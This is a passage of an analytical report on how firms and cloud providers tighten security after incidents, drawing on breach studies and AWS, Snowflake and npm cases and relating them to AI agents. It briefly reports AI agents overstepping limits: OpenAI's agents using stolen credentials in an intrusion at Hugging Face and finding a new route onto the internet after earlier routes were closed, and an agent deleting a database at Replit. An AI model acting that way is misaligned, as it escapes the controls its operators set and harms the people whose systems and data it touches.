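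A sponsor can shape a survey without anyone inventing answers, mainly by influencing which questions it includes and which results reach the headline. Sellers have good reason to publish evidence that companies have too few controls, and less reason to find out whether companies fixed the problem themselves with tools they already owned. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked over 300 security professionals how they secure AI. The most common answer was general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, a result that surprised Zeltser (2026, *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*). AI-specific security products came last. A survey that covered only new AI products would miss much of the tightening.

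### A survey that could measure the change

Each of these surveys covers a single point in time, so it can show that a company had an incident during the year and has an approval rule today, but not which came first. Even a strong link between incidents and controls would be hard to interpret, because companies with good monitoring notice more incidents, and companies with many agents are likely to have more incidents and more rules.

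Repeated surveys give only a little evidence of whether change spreads to other organisations. KPMG surveys executives about AI every quarter, and its third-quarter results for 2026, from 2,131 executives in 20 countries, came after the July incident. According to newmoney's *KPMG*, a Greek news report, 55% of organisations had a formal layer of AI controls. Without an earlier figure, this can't show a change. Use of agents also grew, with 34% of organisations reporting significant use by staff, up from 25% in the first quarter. Any increase in controls might simply be because there were more agents to control.

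A better survey would be funded by someone with nothing to sell and would question the same organisations every six months. It would ask about specific controls, such as whether software blocks an agent from deleting live data without a person's approval. Each organisation would give the date the control took effect and supply a settings file or test result as evidence. Researchers would ask separately, in neutral terms, when incidents happened and what harm they did. They would also ask when controls were loosened or removed.

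The researchers could then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose they follow 400 companies, and 100 of them have an incident between two rounds. In those 100, the share with the deletion block rises from 30% to 55%, a gain of 25 points. In the other 300, it rises from 28% to 43%, a gain of 15 points. The estimated effect of having an incident is the difference, 10 points. The affected companies would probably have gained the other 15 points anyway, because of new laws, cheaper tools or news of other companies' incidents.

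Even this survey would be rather small. If no company removed the block, the margin of error on the 10-point estimate would be about 9 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Convincing evidence would require more companies, or several survey rounds with similar results.

The comparison would also leave out the kind of change that Reuters found at the banks. Everyone in the security business heard about the Hugging Face incident, so companies without an incident of their own were affected too. If the news led companies with and without incidents to tighten controls equally, subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove the effect of the news. To measure how far an incident's effect spreads, researchers would need companies to which the news mattered more and companies to which it mattered less. They could compare companies that were already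 running agents in sandboxes like OpenAI's with similar companies whose agents could only read documents, and check that controls in the two groups had been changing at the same pace before July. They would also need to compare companies under the same regulator, or they might mistake the effect of an examiner's questions for the effect of the news.

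## What do studies of ordinary cyber attacks show about how firms respond?

When Amazon or OpenAI tightened a control after an incident, nobody could observe what the company would have done without the incident. Researchers who study ordinary cyber attacks can partly get around this problem by comparing victims with similar firms that reported no attack. They can do this because thousands of firms have been attacked and American law makes firms disclose many of the attacks. Victims generally add protection, but the average increase is modest, and some also cut back on new projects and research.

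### Ransomware and security products

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. Ransomware locks an organisation's files, and the attackers demand payment to unlock them. The researchers matched each victim with an organisation in the same narrow industry class that had a similar number of employees and no recorded attack.

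The researchers used a commercial database of installed technology to find which security products each organisation had in 2018 and 2022. They left out the database's 2020 edition because they often knew only the year of an attack, so they couldn't always tell whether that edition came before or after it. They sorted the products into 12 categories, such as firewalls and antivirus software, and then into the five functions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends every organisation cover: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Their main measure of how broad an organisation's protection is was the number of functions its products covered. In 2022, only 2% of the sites in the whole database had products for all five.

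### How difference-in-differences works

The victims covered an average of 1.54 functions in 2018 and 2.42 in 2022, a rise of 0.88. The average for the other organisations also rose, from 1.51 to 1.93, so difference-in-differences subtracts their rise from the victims' rise to estimate the effect of the attacks.

| | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.54 | 2.42 | 0.88 |
| Not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.42 |
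| Difference | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The result from unrounded data is 0.47, or roughly one extra function for every two organisations attacked. Almost half of the increase among victims would probably have happened without an attack.

Hajizada and colleagues get the 0.47 from a regression, which also yields a margin of error:

Y = β₀ + β₁·TREAT + β₂·AFTER + β₃·(TREAT × AFTER) + ε

Y is the number of functions an organisation covers. TREAT is 1 for victims and 0 otherwise, and AFTER is 1 in 2022 and 0 in 2018. β₀ is the level for unattacked organisations in 2018 (1.51), β₁ is the gap between the groups in 2018 (0.02), and β₂ is the change that both groups shared (0.41). β₃ is the effect of the attack, because only victims in 2022 have both TREAT and AFTER equal to 1. ε covers all other differences between organisations. The standard error of β₃ is 0.171, which gives a 95% confidence interval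 of about 0.14 to 0.81, so the effect is unlikely to be zero but its size is uncertain.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had been attacked. The groups started almost level, which is reassuring, but they could still have been changing at different rates. Suppose the victims were buying new technology of every kind faster than the other organisations. That would have given attackers more ways in, and the victims would have bought more security products even without an attack. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the groups over several years before the event, but Hajizada and colleagues cannot do so because they have data for only one earlier year.

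### What the victims added

Hajizada and colleagues repeated the calculation for three other measures. The intervals below follow from their standard errors.

| Measure | Change, attacked | Change, not attacked | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered (of 5) | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.81 |
| Core product types (of 4) | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.64 | 0.27 to 1.00 |
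| Product categories (of 12) | 2.44 | 1.58 | 0.86 | 0.06 to 1.66 |
| Total security products | 4.08 | 2.65 | 1.51 | −0.31 to 3.33 |

The four core types are firewalls, software that manages identities and access, protection for individual computers, and systems that collect security logs and raise alerts. Attacked and unattacked organisations differ most on these types, because the unattacked ones did not add any on average. The identity software and the logging systems have direct counterparts in the governance of agents, namely separate identities and monitoring.

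The estimated effect on total products is positive but not statistically significant. Organisations varied so much that the data fit anything from a slight fall to three extra products, so attacks may still have affected the total. Hajizada and colleagues care less about this measure because it counts three firewalls as three products.

They also conclude that attacks pushed victims towards bigger suppliers. Victims' average number of products from the five largest vendors in each category rose from 2.29 to 7.57, while the other group's rose from 2.73 to 7.06. For products from "platform" vendors, which sell in at least two categories, the average rose from 0.76 to 7.31 among victims and from 1.04 to 7.25 in the other group.

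This result is less reliable than the others. The two groups ended almost level on platform vendors, and the effect is significant only after the researchers convert the counts to logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so they added 0.01 to every count. On that scale, going from no products to one counts for more than six times as much as going from one to two. The victims started with an average of 0.76, so at least 24% of them must have had none. The researchers also must have counted products from the largest vendors differently from security products overall, because in 2022 the victims averaged 7.57 of the former but only 6.51 of the latter. An attack may well lead a firm to choose a big, familiar supplier, but these figures are weak evidence of it.

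Another limit is that the study covers only attacks that organisations disclosed. These were probably more serious than undisclosed ones, so the average attack may have a smaller effect than the study estimates. Some of the comparison organisations may also have hidden attacks of their own, which would make the estimate too low. The database publisher changed its product classification between 2018 and 2022, and the comparison cancels that out only if the change affected both groups equally. The most important limit for governance is that the data record which products an organisation had installed, but not how it used them. They would not show whether anyone was assigned to read the alerts from new log-monitoring software, or whether an organisation had tightened the settings on a firewall it already owned.

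### Security staff, lawyers and publicists

Organisations were slightly more likely to advertise cyber security jobs in the six months after a data breach became public. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) compared 1,435 organisations that had a breach with 87,628 that had none, covering the six months before and after each breach became public. A breach raised the probability that an organisation advertised a cyber security job in a given month by 2.1 percentage points. That probability averaged about 25% in the breached group.

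The effect was also delayed. It was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 in the next three, and it was visible in the monthly figures only from the third month. Managers need time to decide how to respond to a breach and to get a post approved.

Bana and colleagues used a broad definition of cyber security jobs, which includes database administrators and people who run networks. For information security analysts alone, the effect was 0.8 points. They found no significant effect for people who design networks, and inferred that firms were mainly trying to get better at detecting threats.

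Job adverts for lawyers and public relations staff rose by the same 2.1 points. The researchers call this hiring "symbolic" because it deals with the aftermath of a breach without fixing the weakness. The label is a little harsh, since a breached firm may need a lawyer to meet its duty to notify customers. In the final version of their study, they found that firms often recruited public relations staff before security staff. They estimate that the extra hiring of all three kinds cost the average breached firm about $62,000 a year in wages.

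Firms advertised for a different mix of staff after breaches that drew heavy media coverage. Adverts for security staff rose by 6.6 points, while those for lawyers and publicists did not rise significantly. Splitting the breaches by Google searches gave a similar result. Coverage was almost unrelated to the size of a breach, apart from 21 breaches of more than a million records each, so it did not merely reflect size. Other kinds of severity could still explain part of the difference. For example, a leak of medical records might attract reporters and alarm managers even if it involved few people.

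Two further comparisons make it more likely that breaches caused firms to seek security staff. Adverts for unrelated jobs did not rise, so the breached firms were not simply expanding. Advertising for security staff also rose after hacking and card fraud (3.6 points), but not significantly after the loss of paper files or laptops. The main weakness is that an advert shows only that a firm intended to hire, not that it did. A firm that brought in an outside security company or retrained its own staff would also appear not to have responded.

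### Does it matter how much the breach cost, or who noticed it?

Firms are more likely to increase security spending after more expensive attacks, according to research cited by Hajizada and colleagues. The research used 496 responses to the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2018 to 2020. Firms described their most disruptive attack of the past year, placed its cost in one of 12 bands and ticked the steps they had taken since, from a list that included increased security spending. Each step up the cost scale, for example from £1,000–£5,000 to £5,000–£10,000, raised the odds of increased spending by about 27%.

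Cost seemed to matter more when someone outside the firm had discovered the attack. In those cases each step up in cost multiplied the odds by about 1.7, compared with 1.1 when the firm had noticed the attack itself. The researchers' explanation is that a firm that learns of a breach from a bank or a customer has failed both to keep the attacker out and to notice the attack.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The reported p-value for the difference is 0.044, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but it matches a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The more common two-sided test gives about 0.09. The researchers also had to judge who discovered each attack from brief survey answers, and they counted a crashed website as the firm's own discovery and disruption to staff as an outsider's. Because every firm in the analysis had suffered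 an attack, the results show which attacks prompt more spending, but not how much of that spending would have happened without an attack.

### Spending beyond security products

A firm can also respond by replacing the systems that let the attacker in. Li, Leung and Yue (2023), in *Where is IT in Information Security?*, followed 311 listed American firms for eight years. They found that firms that understood the threats they faced well responded to breaches by investing more in general information technology than in security products. For example, a firm with known flaws in an old customer database could replace the database instead of adding another monitoring tool. Li and colleagues argue that replacing weak systems protects a firm more fully, provided its staff know enough to do the work well.

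Breaches and investment affect each other, so the researchers had to study both effects together. An earlier version by Li, with 260 firms, used a panel vector autoregression, which predicts each year's investment and breaches from the previous values of both. This method is good at establishing which came first but less convincing on cause, because something else, such as a new chief executive, might precede both the breach and the spending.

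Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, matched breached firms with similar unbreached ones and compared them using difference-in-differences. After a breach, firms' IT investment became more intensive, but their new IT investments fell. For example, a retailer might renew its payment system and hire contractors to repair its network, but postpone a planned shopping app.

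Firms with a strong culture of quality increased their spending more, and firms that valued innovation cut their new investments less. That makes sense if a breach gives managers a reason to do more of what they already believe in. But "intensity" usually means spending relative to a firm's size, so if Wang and colleagues measured it against sales, it could have risen because sales fell.

### Lower spending on research

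Firms may pay for repairs partly by cutting research. Singh, Rana and colleagues (2025) followed 355 listed American firms between 2004 and 2024. In the two to five years after a firm disclosed a breach, its spending on research and development fell by two to three percentage points of sales, from an average of 11%. They attribute this to managers cutting risky long-term spending to reassure investors.

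The estimates for particular kinds of firm are hard to believe. For high-tech firms, they imply a fall in research spending of about 16 points, which is more than the average firm in the sample spends on research. High-tech firms spend more than average, but the size of the fall still suggests that the estimate reflects something besides breaches. The study also has no matched comparison firms.

*Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) did match each victim with similar firms, but it covered only 58 attacks. Victims' research spending was lower by about 0.4% of total assets over the three years after an attack and 0.3% over five, though both results are significant only by a lenient standard. Victims were also about six percentage points less likely to pay a dividend. Tosun found no significant change in sales growth, profitability or the rate at which firms replaced their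 chief executives. Together, the two studies make it likely that firms cut research spending slightly after an attack.

### How large and how lasting is the response?

Most attacked firms do not transform their security. Half an extra function, or an advert in 27 months out of 100 instead of 25, is a modest change for an organisation that has just learned that its defences failed. These averages could mean that every victim did a little more, or that a minority did a great deal while the rest did nothing. Bana and colleagues' result for publicity and the British survey's result for cost both favour the second possibility.

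Firms still had the extra products in 2022, two to three years after the attacks, so the response was not short-lived. But firms tend to keep products once they have paid for them and connected them to their other systems. A rule that requires a manager's signature is much easier to abandon, and none of this research tracked such rules. The hiring study stops after six months, too early to show whether firms kept the new posts when they next cut their budgets.

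### Which explanations does the evidence favour?

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, offer a useful test of the economic account. In their model, a rational, fully informed firm with enough money should not change its policies after an attack, because it already knew the risk and had chosen how much of it to accept. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, the attack is bad luck that changes neither the probability of a breach nor its cost, so the best amount to spend stays the same.

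Attacked firms were more likely to increase their board's oversight of risk, according to Stulz in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, a summary of an earlier version of the same research. They also cut the share of bonuses in their chief executives' pay and replaced some stock options, which reward risk-taking, with restricted shares. Few of these firms were short of money, so financial pressure does not explain much of the change. More likely, managers learned from the attack that the risk was higher than they had thought. Stulz adds that their new estimate could be an overreaction, and the data cannot rule that out.

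The evidence also fits Cyert and March's account of learning, which predicts a specific repair close to the failure. Firms hired security staff after hacking but not after losing paper files. The broader coverage that Hajizada and colleagues found can also fit this account, because they estimate less than one extra function per victim. A hospital that discovers during a ransomware attack that it has no recovery software, and then buys some, has made a narrow repair that adds one function to its coverage.

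Threat rigidity is the theory that people under threat fall back on familiar methods and tighter central control. It explains why attacked firms started fewer IT projects and spent less on research, which neither a better estimate of the risk nor a specific repair obviously requires. It also fits the greater role for boards. It is less able to explain why victims spent more on technology, since it often predicts cost-cutting. Wang and colleagues conclude that firms learn from the failure and become rigid at the same time, and the rest of the evidence supports this.

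The evidence that firms adopt rules for show is mixed. Equal increases in security staff and in lawyers and publicists suggest that appearances matter, but the extra security hiring after well-publicised breaches suggests that outside attention can also lead to real security work. These studies provide little evidence about imitation, because any copying by the unattacked organisations is part of the 0.42 functions that the comparison subtracts.

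### What carries over to AI agents?

The delay probably also applies to incidents involving AI agents. If firms take about three months to start recruiting after a breach, announcements in the first weeks after an agent incident will mostly cover emergency measures. OpenAI blocked the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion on the day it linked its agents to the breach, but it did not announce its central stop system until November.

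Publicity probably leads firms to do more after AI agent incidents too, so the famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Reporters examined what OpenAI and Amazon did after their incidents. No reporters will be watching a medium-sized insurer whose agent sends a few files to the wrong customer, and evidence from data breaches suggests the insurer will do less.

Agents are also new IT projects, so Wang and colleagues' result implies that a firm might postpone new agents after an ordinary attack that had nothing to do with them. It would have fewer agents than planned, but the ones it already had would keep all their permissions.

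Each restriction on an agent may make it less useful, however, whereas a firewall mostly keeps out people the firm never wanted inside. Managers therefore have a reason to hold back with agents. On the other hand, withdrawing an agent's right to delete files can take only a few minutes and requires no purchases or new staff. Firms could respond more or less strongly to agent incidents than to ransomware, and the existing studies do not settle which.

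The data used in these studies would also miss much of how firms tighten governance of AI agents. Peer review for production access at AWS and separate databases at Replit are substantial changes, but neither would necessarily appear in a list of installed security products or a month's job adverts. Anyone who wants to repeat this research for agents will need records of permissions and approval rules, which companies rarely publish.

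Firms harmed by their own AI agents would also be harder to identify. Bana and colleagues could use breach records because every American state requires firms to report breaches of personal data. A company whose agent deletes company files or takes down the company website may have no duty to tell the public. Amazon publicly discussed its December outage only after a newspaper reported it in February.

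## How did cloud and software security tighten after their major breaches?

Companies rarely publish what their agents are allowed to do, but monitoring companies can read the security settings of thousands of cloud customers directly. Those settings provide a year-by-year record of how controls spread after well-known breaches. A control can spread when customers change their own settings or when the provider changes the default, which applies unless a customer changes it. Customers who had to act for themselves often took years. New defaults worked faster, but most covered only what customers created afterwards.

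### Capital One and the credentials service

In 2019 an attacker stole personal data on about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from Capital One, a US bank that kept the data on AWS. Programs on a machine rented from AWS need credentials to reach storage and databases, and a service available on the machine provides them. The attacker got a badly configured system at the bank to request these credentials and send them back to the attacker.

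AWS released a safer version of the service that November, four months after the bank disclosed the breach. The new version required a program to open a session before requesting any data, which made this kind of theft much harder. The timing suggests that the breach prompted or at least hastened the change, though AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) describes both versions as "fully secure" and the new one as extra protection. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* links the old version to the breach and to a letter from US senator Ron Wyden.

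The old version kept working, however, so customers had to switch it off to get the full benefit. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has measured how many of its customers' machines require the new version. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from its *State of Cloud Security*, and those for 2024 come from its *State of Cloud Security* (2024).

| Date | All machines | Average across organisations | Recently launched machines | Machines over a year old |
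|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 7% | 11% | Not given | Not given |
| October 2023 | 21% | 25% | 31% | 13% |
| September 2024 | 32% | 47% | 42% | 10% |

In October 2025, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) put the share at "one in two" machines, with older ones still behind. Read literally, that is up from 32% of all machines, but if it refers to the average across organisations, it is up only from 47%. Datadog published no figure for this setting in its November 2026 edition.

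Almost three years of voluntary adoption had therefore brought the share to 7%. It rose by 14 percentage points over the next 13 months and by 11 in the 11 months after that. AWS was changing its defaults during the same period:

- In late 2022 it let customers build the requirement into the template from which they start machines.
- In March 2023 it released a new version of its own operating system, Amazon Linux, with the requirement switched on.
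- In November 2023 it did the same for machines started through the quick route in its web console.
- In March 2024, according to AWS (2024), customers could make the safer version the default for all their new machines in a region.
- From mid-2024, newly released types of machine were to use only the safer version unless the customer turned the old one back on.

Datadog credits both the defaults and growing awareness of the risk, and its figures can't separate the two. The figures show that the change came mainly through new machines. In October 2023, 21% of all machines required the safer version. Eleven months later, only 10% of machines more than a year old did, and nearly all of those must have been running during the earlier count. Customers had most likely replaced many of the protected machines and left the unprotected ones running. Datadog also drew on a wider group of customers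 in 2024, which may explain some of the difference.

Most customers also had no technical reason to wait. In 2024, 70% of machines had used only the safer version during the previous two weeks, but just 32% required it. At least 38% of machines could apparently have switched off the old version without disrupting any program. A two-week check could miss a program that runs once a month and might still need the old version, but such programs probably don't explain most of the gap.

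Organisations with many machines seem to have moved more slowly. In 2024, the average organisation required the safer version on a share of its machines well above the share for all machines combined. Datadog's *From detection to enforcement* describes the migration as potentially heavy work for large organisations such as Slack. Someone has to find every old program, update it and check that nothing breaks. In 2024, 23% of organisations required the safer version everywhere and 22% required it nowhere.

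### Exposed storage at Amazon

Amazon's storage service keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, but many customers made theirs public by mistake. Amazon tried warnings before it tried blocking public access. According to TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security*, in November 2017 it added permission checks and a banner that marked public buckets, but neither seemed to work.

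On 15 November 2018 Amazon introduced a setting that blocks public access to every bucket in an account, including any the customer creates later. The block overrides any other permission that would make a file public (AWS, 2018). The next day Fleishman (2018) wrote that Amazon was "finally" offering a simple way to lock down data.

The block was optional for existing buckets, but it was the default for new ones made in Amazon's web console. Many companies create buckets with scripts, and the block wasn't on by default for those buckets until April 2023. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) told customers four months ahead that the default would then apply to all new buckets and that existing buckets would not change.

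Datadog found Amazon S3's public access block on 52% of buckets in October 2022, 72% a year later and 79% in September 2024. In its 2025 study, Datadog described adoption as levelling off. Tafani-Dereeper notes that the default setting doesn't apply to buckets created before April 2023.

The default can't have produced the whole rise between 2022 and 2023. If every new bucket had the block and no customer changed or deleted an old one, the total number of buckets would have had to grow by about 71% in a year for the unprotected share to fall from 48% to 28%. Unless many old buckets were deleted, some customers must have switched on the block themselves, or Datadog's sample must have changed.

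Companies also adopted the block voluntarily much faster than they did the change to the credentials service. One setting covers a whole account, and few businesses want strangers reading their files, so the block disrupts nothing for most of them. The console default also helped. Predictions of how quickly companies will adopt an optional control on agents should therefore account for how much work it takes and what it would break.

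The share of buckets that were public barely changed, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024, even though the share covered by the block rose by six or seven percentage points. Most of the newly covered buckets had probably been private already, so the block protects them against a future mistake. Some buckets are public on purpose, for example to hold images for a website. But the security company Tenable, in scans reported by CIO Dive, found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public storage buckets between October 2024 and March 2025. If the two companies' samples are comparable, about one in 700 of all buckets is public and contains sensitive data.

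Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had a better result. In November 2023, Microsoft began blocking public access to new storage accounts by default, and the share of public containers fell from 5% to 2.6% within about a year. Azure started with more public storage, so a new default may help most where the old one was least strict.

### Snowflake and compulsory second-factor login

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. From April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords, some of them several years old, to enter its customers' accounts. CyberScoop reported that as many as 165 companies were potentially exposed. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated, told SecurityWeek that it had found no breach of Snowflake's own systems. The thieves needed only a password because the accounts didn't require a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

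Snowflake tightened its login rules after the thefts, even though the leaked passwords were its customers'. Previously, individual users had to enrol in second-factor login themselves. In June 2024, Snowflake announced that it was developing a plan to require it. ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA* reports that in July Snowflake let customers' administrators require it for their staff. Snowflake then made a second factor the default for users of new accounts from October, about six months after the thefts began.

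Existing accounts took far longer. Late in 2024 Snowflake announced that it would block all password-only logins by November 2025. The later timetable, in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, has these stages:

| Planned period | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone using a password on Snowflake's own web interface |
| May to July 2026 | New users, whichever tool they sign in from, and new automated connections |
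| August to October 2026 | All remaining users and automated connections |

The deadline slipped by a total of 11 months. Snowflake added the last two months in October 2025, after customers complained that the stages were too complicated. It also offered extensions to customers with complex systems (*The New Strong Authentication Hub*, 2026). Trial accounts and "reader" accounts are exempt. Even without further delays, the last accounts would have remained open to password-only login for about two and a half years after the first thefts.

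Automated connections caused much of the delay. Cybersecurity Dive reports that programs rather than people account for most logins to Snowflake, and a program can't read a code from a phone. Its owner has to give it a different kind of credential, and Snowflake said customers typically need up to a year to make this change. Snowflake (2025) interviewed more than 100 customers and added new ways of signing in to make the requirement workable.

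Outsiders can't track how many Snowflake customers adopted a second login factor over time. The company declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many used one, and Snowflake's *What's New in Security* reports a "significant increase" without giving a number. Outsiders can at least check whether a second factor is required by trying to log in with only a password.

The thefts very probably caused the change. Snowflake presents the change as part of CISA's voluntary pledge on secure products, but it signed the pledge in late July 2024, after announcing that it was planning a requirement. The pledge may have influenced how far Snowflake went. AWS, Google and Microsoft were also introducing second-factor rules for some or all customers, so Snowflake was following its industry as well.

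### Heartbleed and the limits of a patch

A software flaw is simpler for organisations to fix, because they can install a corrected version. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted connections to much of the web. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the secret keys that prove a website's identity.

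Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet repeatedly for their 2014 study *The Matter of Heartbleed*. They estimated that 24–55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were initially vulnerable to the Heartbleed bug. Two days after its disclosure, 11% still were. Patching slowed after about two weeks, and roughly 3% remained vulnerable almost two months after the disclosure.

The patch spread far faster than Amazon's safer credentials service because the danger was public and immediate, and installing it seldom required anyone to rewrite a program. But an attacker might already have copied a website's secret key, so owners also had to replace the certificate based on it. Most owners fixed the flaw, but only about 10% of vulnerable sites replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those reused the same key, which gave them no protection.

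Durumeric and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is rare in this field. About three weeks after the disclosure, they emailed the operators of some still-vulnerable systems and held back the emails to a comparison group. Eight days later, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks, so direct warnings evidently prompt some patching that publicity alone does not. Even so, about 60% of the warned group remained unpatched after eight days.

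The OpenSSL project changed much more than most users of its software did. In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), James Walden compared trends in the project's work before and after Heartbleed and looked for a break at the date of the disclosure. By the end of 2016, the monthly number of code changes had tripled, the code had become less complex, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The project had also earned a badge for good development practice from an industry scheme.

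OpenSSL had been short of money and staff, and Heartbleed brought new investment. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, the project had been spending far too little because the people who would suffer from a flaw weren't paying to prevent it. Walden studied only one project, with no similar one for comparison, so the method can't rule out another cause around the same time. But another main cause is unlikely, because the change was large and the new funding was closely tied to Heartbleed.

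Walden warns against judging security by the number of known vulnerabilities, which rose after Heartbleed because people had started looking for them. Counts of shadow agents have the same problem.

### npm and the attacks of 2025

npm is the main public store of JavaScript packages, the ready-made pieces of code from which programmers build websites and other software. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs it. In September 2025 attackers tricked a maintainer into giving up a login and published malicious versions of several very popular packages. Days later a self-copying program known as Shai-Hulud stole maintainers' publishing tokens and used them to infect more packages. A token works like a password for automated publishing, and many npm tokens never expired.

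GitHub responded on 22 September with *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, which proposed to require a second factor for publishing from a maintainer's own computer, make tokens short-lived, and encourage "trusted publishing", in which an automated build system proves its identity without a stored token. From October, new tokens with publishing rights lasted seven days by default and 90 at most. On 9 December, GitHub revoked all remaining older tokens, which had no expiry date.

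GitHub's changes reached existing users within three months of the attacks, while Snowflake's took more than two years. GitHub could cancel the old tokens centrally, and the attack was still spreading, with a second wave of Shai-Hulud arriving in November while the old tokens still worked. Maintainers whose tokens stopped working had an obvious replacement, although they had to repair any publishing scripts that relied on the old tokens.

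The rules make publishing safer but do little to protect companies that install a compromised version. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 60% of organisations were running third-party code released less than 24 hours earlier. It recommends waiting before installing new versions, because other users usually discover a hijacked package within hours. Tighter publishing rules had not ended the attacks by 2026, when variants of Shai-Hulud were still circulating, some built to steal cloud credentials.

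### Who bore the cost?

Customers bore most of the losses from these breaches, even where a different product design would have prevented them. A US regulator fined Capital One, not AWS, and the companies whose data was stolen from Snowflake had to deal with extortion and with their own customers. The providers therefore had less reason to act, much like the banks in Anderson's account of cash machine fraud, which grew careless where customers carried the losses.

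Customers also had to do much of the repair work. They moved their programs to Amazon's safer credentials service and replaced the passwords in their automated connections to Snowflake. Suppliers between Snowflake and its customers had work to do as well. Keboola, whose data service connects to Snowflake, warned customers in its notice *Action Required* that older password-based connections would stop working from 7 September 2026, with no exceptions. At npm, maintainers had to do the work, and many of them were unpaid.

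A provider that changes a default also risks breaking its customers' systems and being blamed for it. That is a sensible reason for caution and explains why Amazon did not change existing buckets and machines. As a result, the oldest systems, which are often the least protected, get the new default last or not at all.

| Case | Time until new users got the safer default | What happened to existing users |
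|---|---|---|
| Credentials service | 44 months from disclosure of the Capital One breach to the first such default | Left as they were |
| Amazon storage | 53 months from the optional block to the default for all new buckets | Left as they were |
| Snowflake | About 6 months from the first thefts | Compulsory in stages, with the last due about 30 months after the first thefts |
| npm | About 1 month from the attacks | Old tokens revoked after about 3 months |

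The providers with more recent incidents acted faster, but four cases are too few to establish a trend, and the threats differed. Snowflake and GitHub both faced criminals who were using stolen credentials against many customers at once, while AWS faced one famous theft and mistakes that customers made one at a time.

### How far does the comparison with agents hold?

The comparison with cloud security holds well for credentials and permissions. An agent signs in to a database much as any other program does, so it can't use a phone code. Short-lived credentials and narrower permissions protect it in the same way. Datadog's 2026 study describes attackers' autonomous agents exploiting the same old weaknesses, combining exposed credential services, overly broad permissions and long-lived secrets in intrusions that lasted several days.

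The study also found that 97% of Azure organisations leave a loose default unchanged: Microsoft automatically creates long-lived keys when a customer sets up its AI service. On Amazon's equivalent service, only 17% of organisations use such keys. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a key on Azure may exist without anyone using it, but the gap is so wide that the default must explain a good part of it.

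The comparison is weaker for what an agent does with its permissions. The owner of an ordinary machine can check that it makes no requests to the old credentials service, then switch the service off with some confidence. An agent's logs are a poorer guide, because an agent that hasn't deleted anything for three months may still try to tomorrow. The owner should probably still remove unused permissions, but the logs can't show that the remaining ones are safe.

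AI agents also have no close equivalent of a software patch. Durumeric and colleagues could test a server and tell whether it still had Heartbleed. After an agent deletes a database, its developer can retrain the model, and later tests may show fewer deletions, but those tests can't show that the agent will never delete one in a situation nobody tested. OpenAI's agents found another way onto the internet in September after the company had closed the routes they used in July.

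Researchers would also struggle to produce an adoption curve for agent controls, because whether an agent has too many permissions depends on its task, whereas a storage bucket either has the block or doesn't. They could count narrower settings, such as whether an agent can delete live data without approval or uses a key that never expires. They would learn a lot about credentials from those counts, but rather little about judgement.

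Safe defaults may also be harder to maintain for agents than for cloud services. Once a company has moved to Amazon's safer credentials service, keeping it takes almost no effort. But each time an agent asks for approval, it interrupts someone, so users have a continuing reason to turn the requests off.

### Which agent products have changed their defaults?

Replit is the clearest case, since it separated customers' test and live databases after its agent deleted a database. Cursor is a coding tool whose agent can connect to outside programs. Once a user had approved a connection, the approval stayed valid even if someone later changed what the connection ran. Version 1.3, released in July 2025, requires new approval after any change. Cursor made this change after the security company Check Point reported the weakness, not in response to a known attack.

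The review rule that AWS cited after its December outage covers its own engineers, so it gave Kiro customers no new default. Vercel's stronger defaults for stored secrets apply to its hosting service and don't limit what an agent may do.

Long-lived keys were still the default on Microsoft Azure in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face. If Microsoft changes that default only for new customers, as AWS did with storage, existing keys will keep working until their owners remove them. Owners may be slow to do so. Datadog found that the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

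## Have security laws and regulators' orders changed what firms do?

Most new cloud defaults did not change existing systems. A law or a regulator's order can cover those systems too, and can set a deadline. Governments have used four main instruments to make organisations improve their security.

| Instrument | Example | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | US state laws on data breaches | Tell the people whose data was exposed |
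| Required control with a deadline | US directive on known software flaws (2021) | Fix each listed flaw by a set date |
| Order against one firm | US bank regulators' orders against Capital One (2020) | Plan improvements and report on them until the regulator is satisfied |
| Condition of sale | Security terms in US government contracts | Meet the terms or lose the business |

The evidence is best for disclosure laws. American states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

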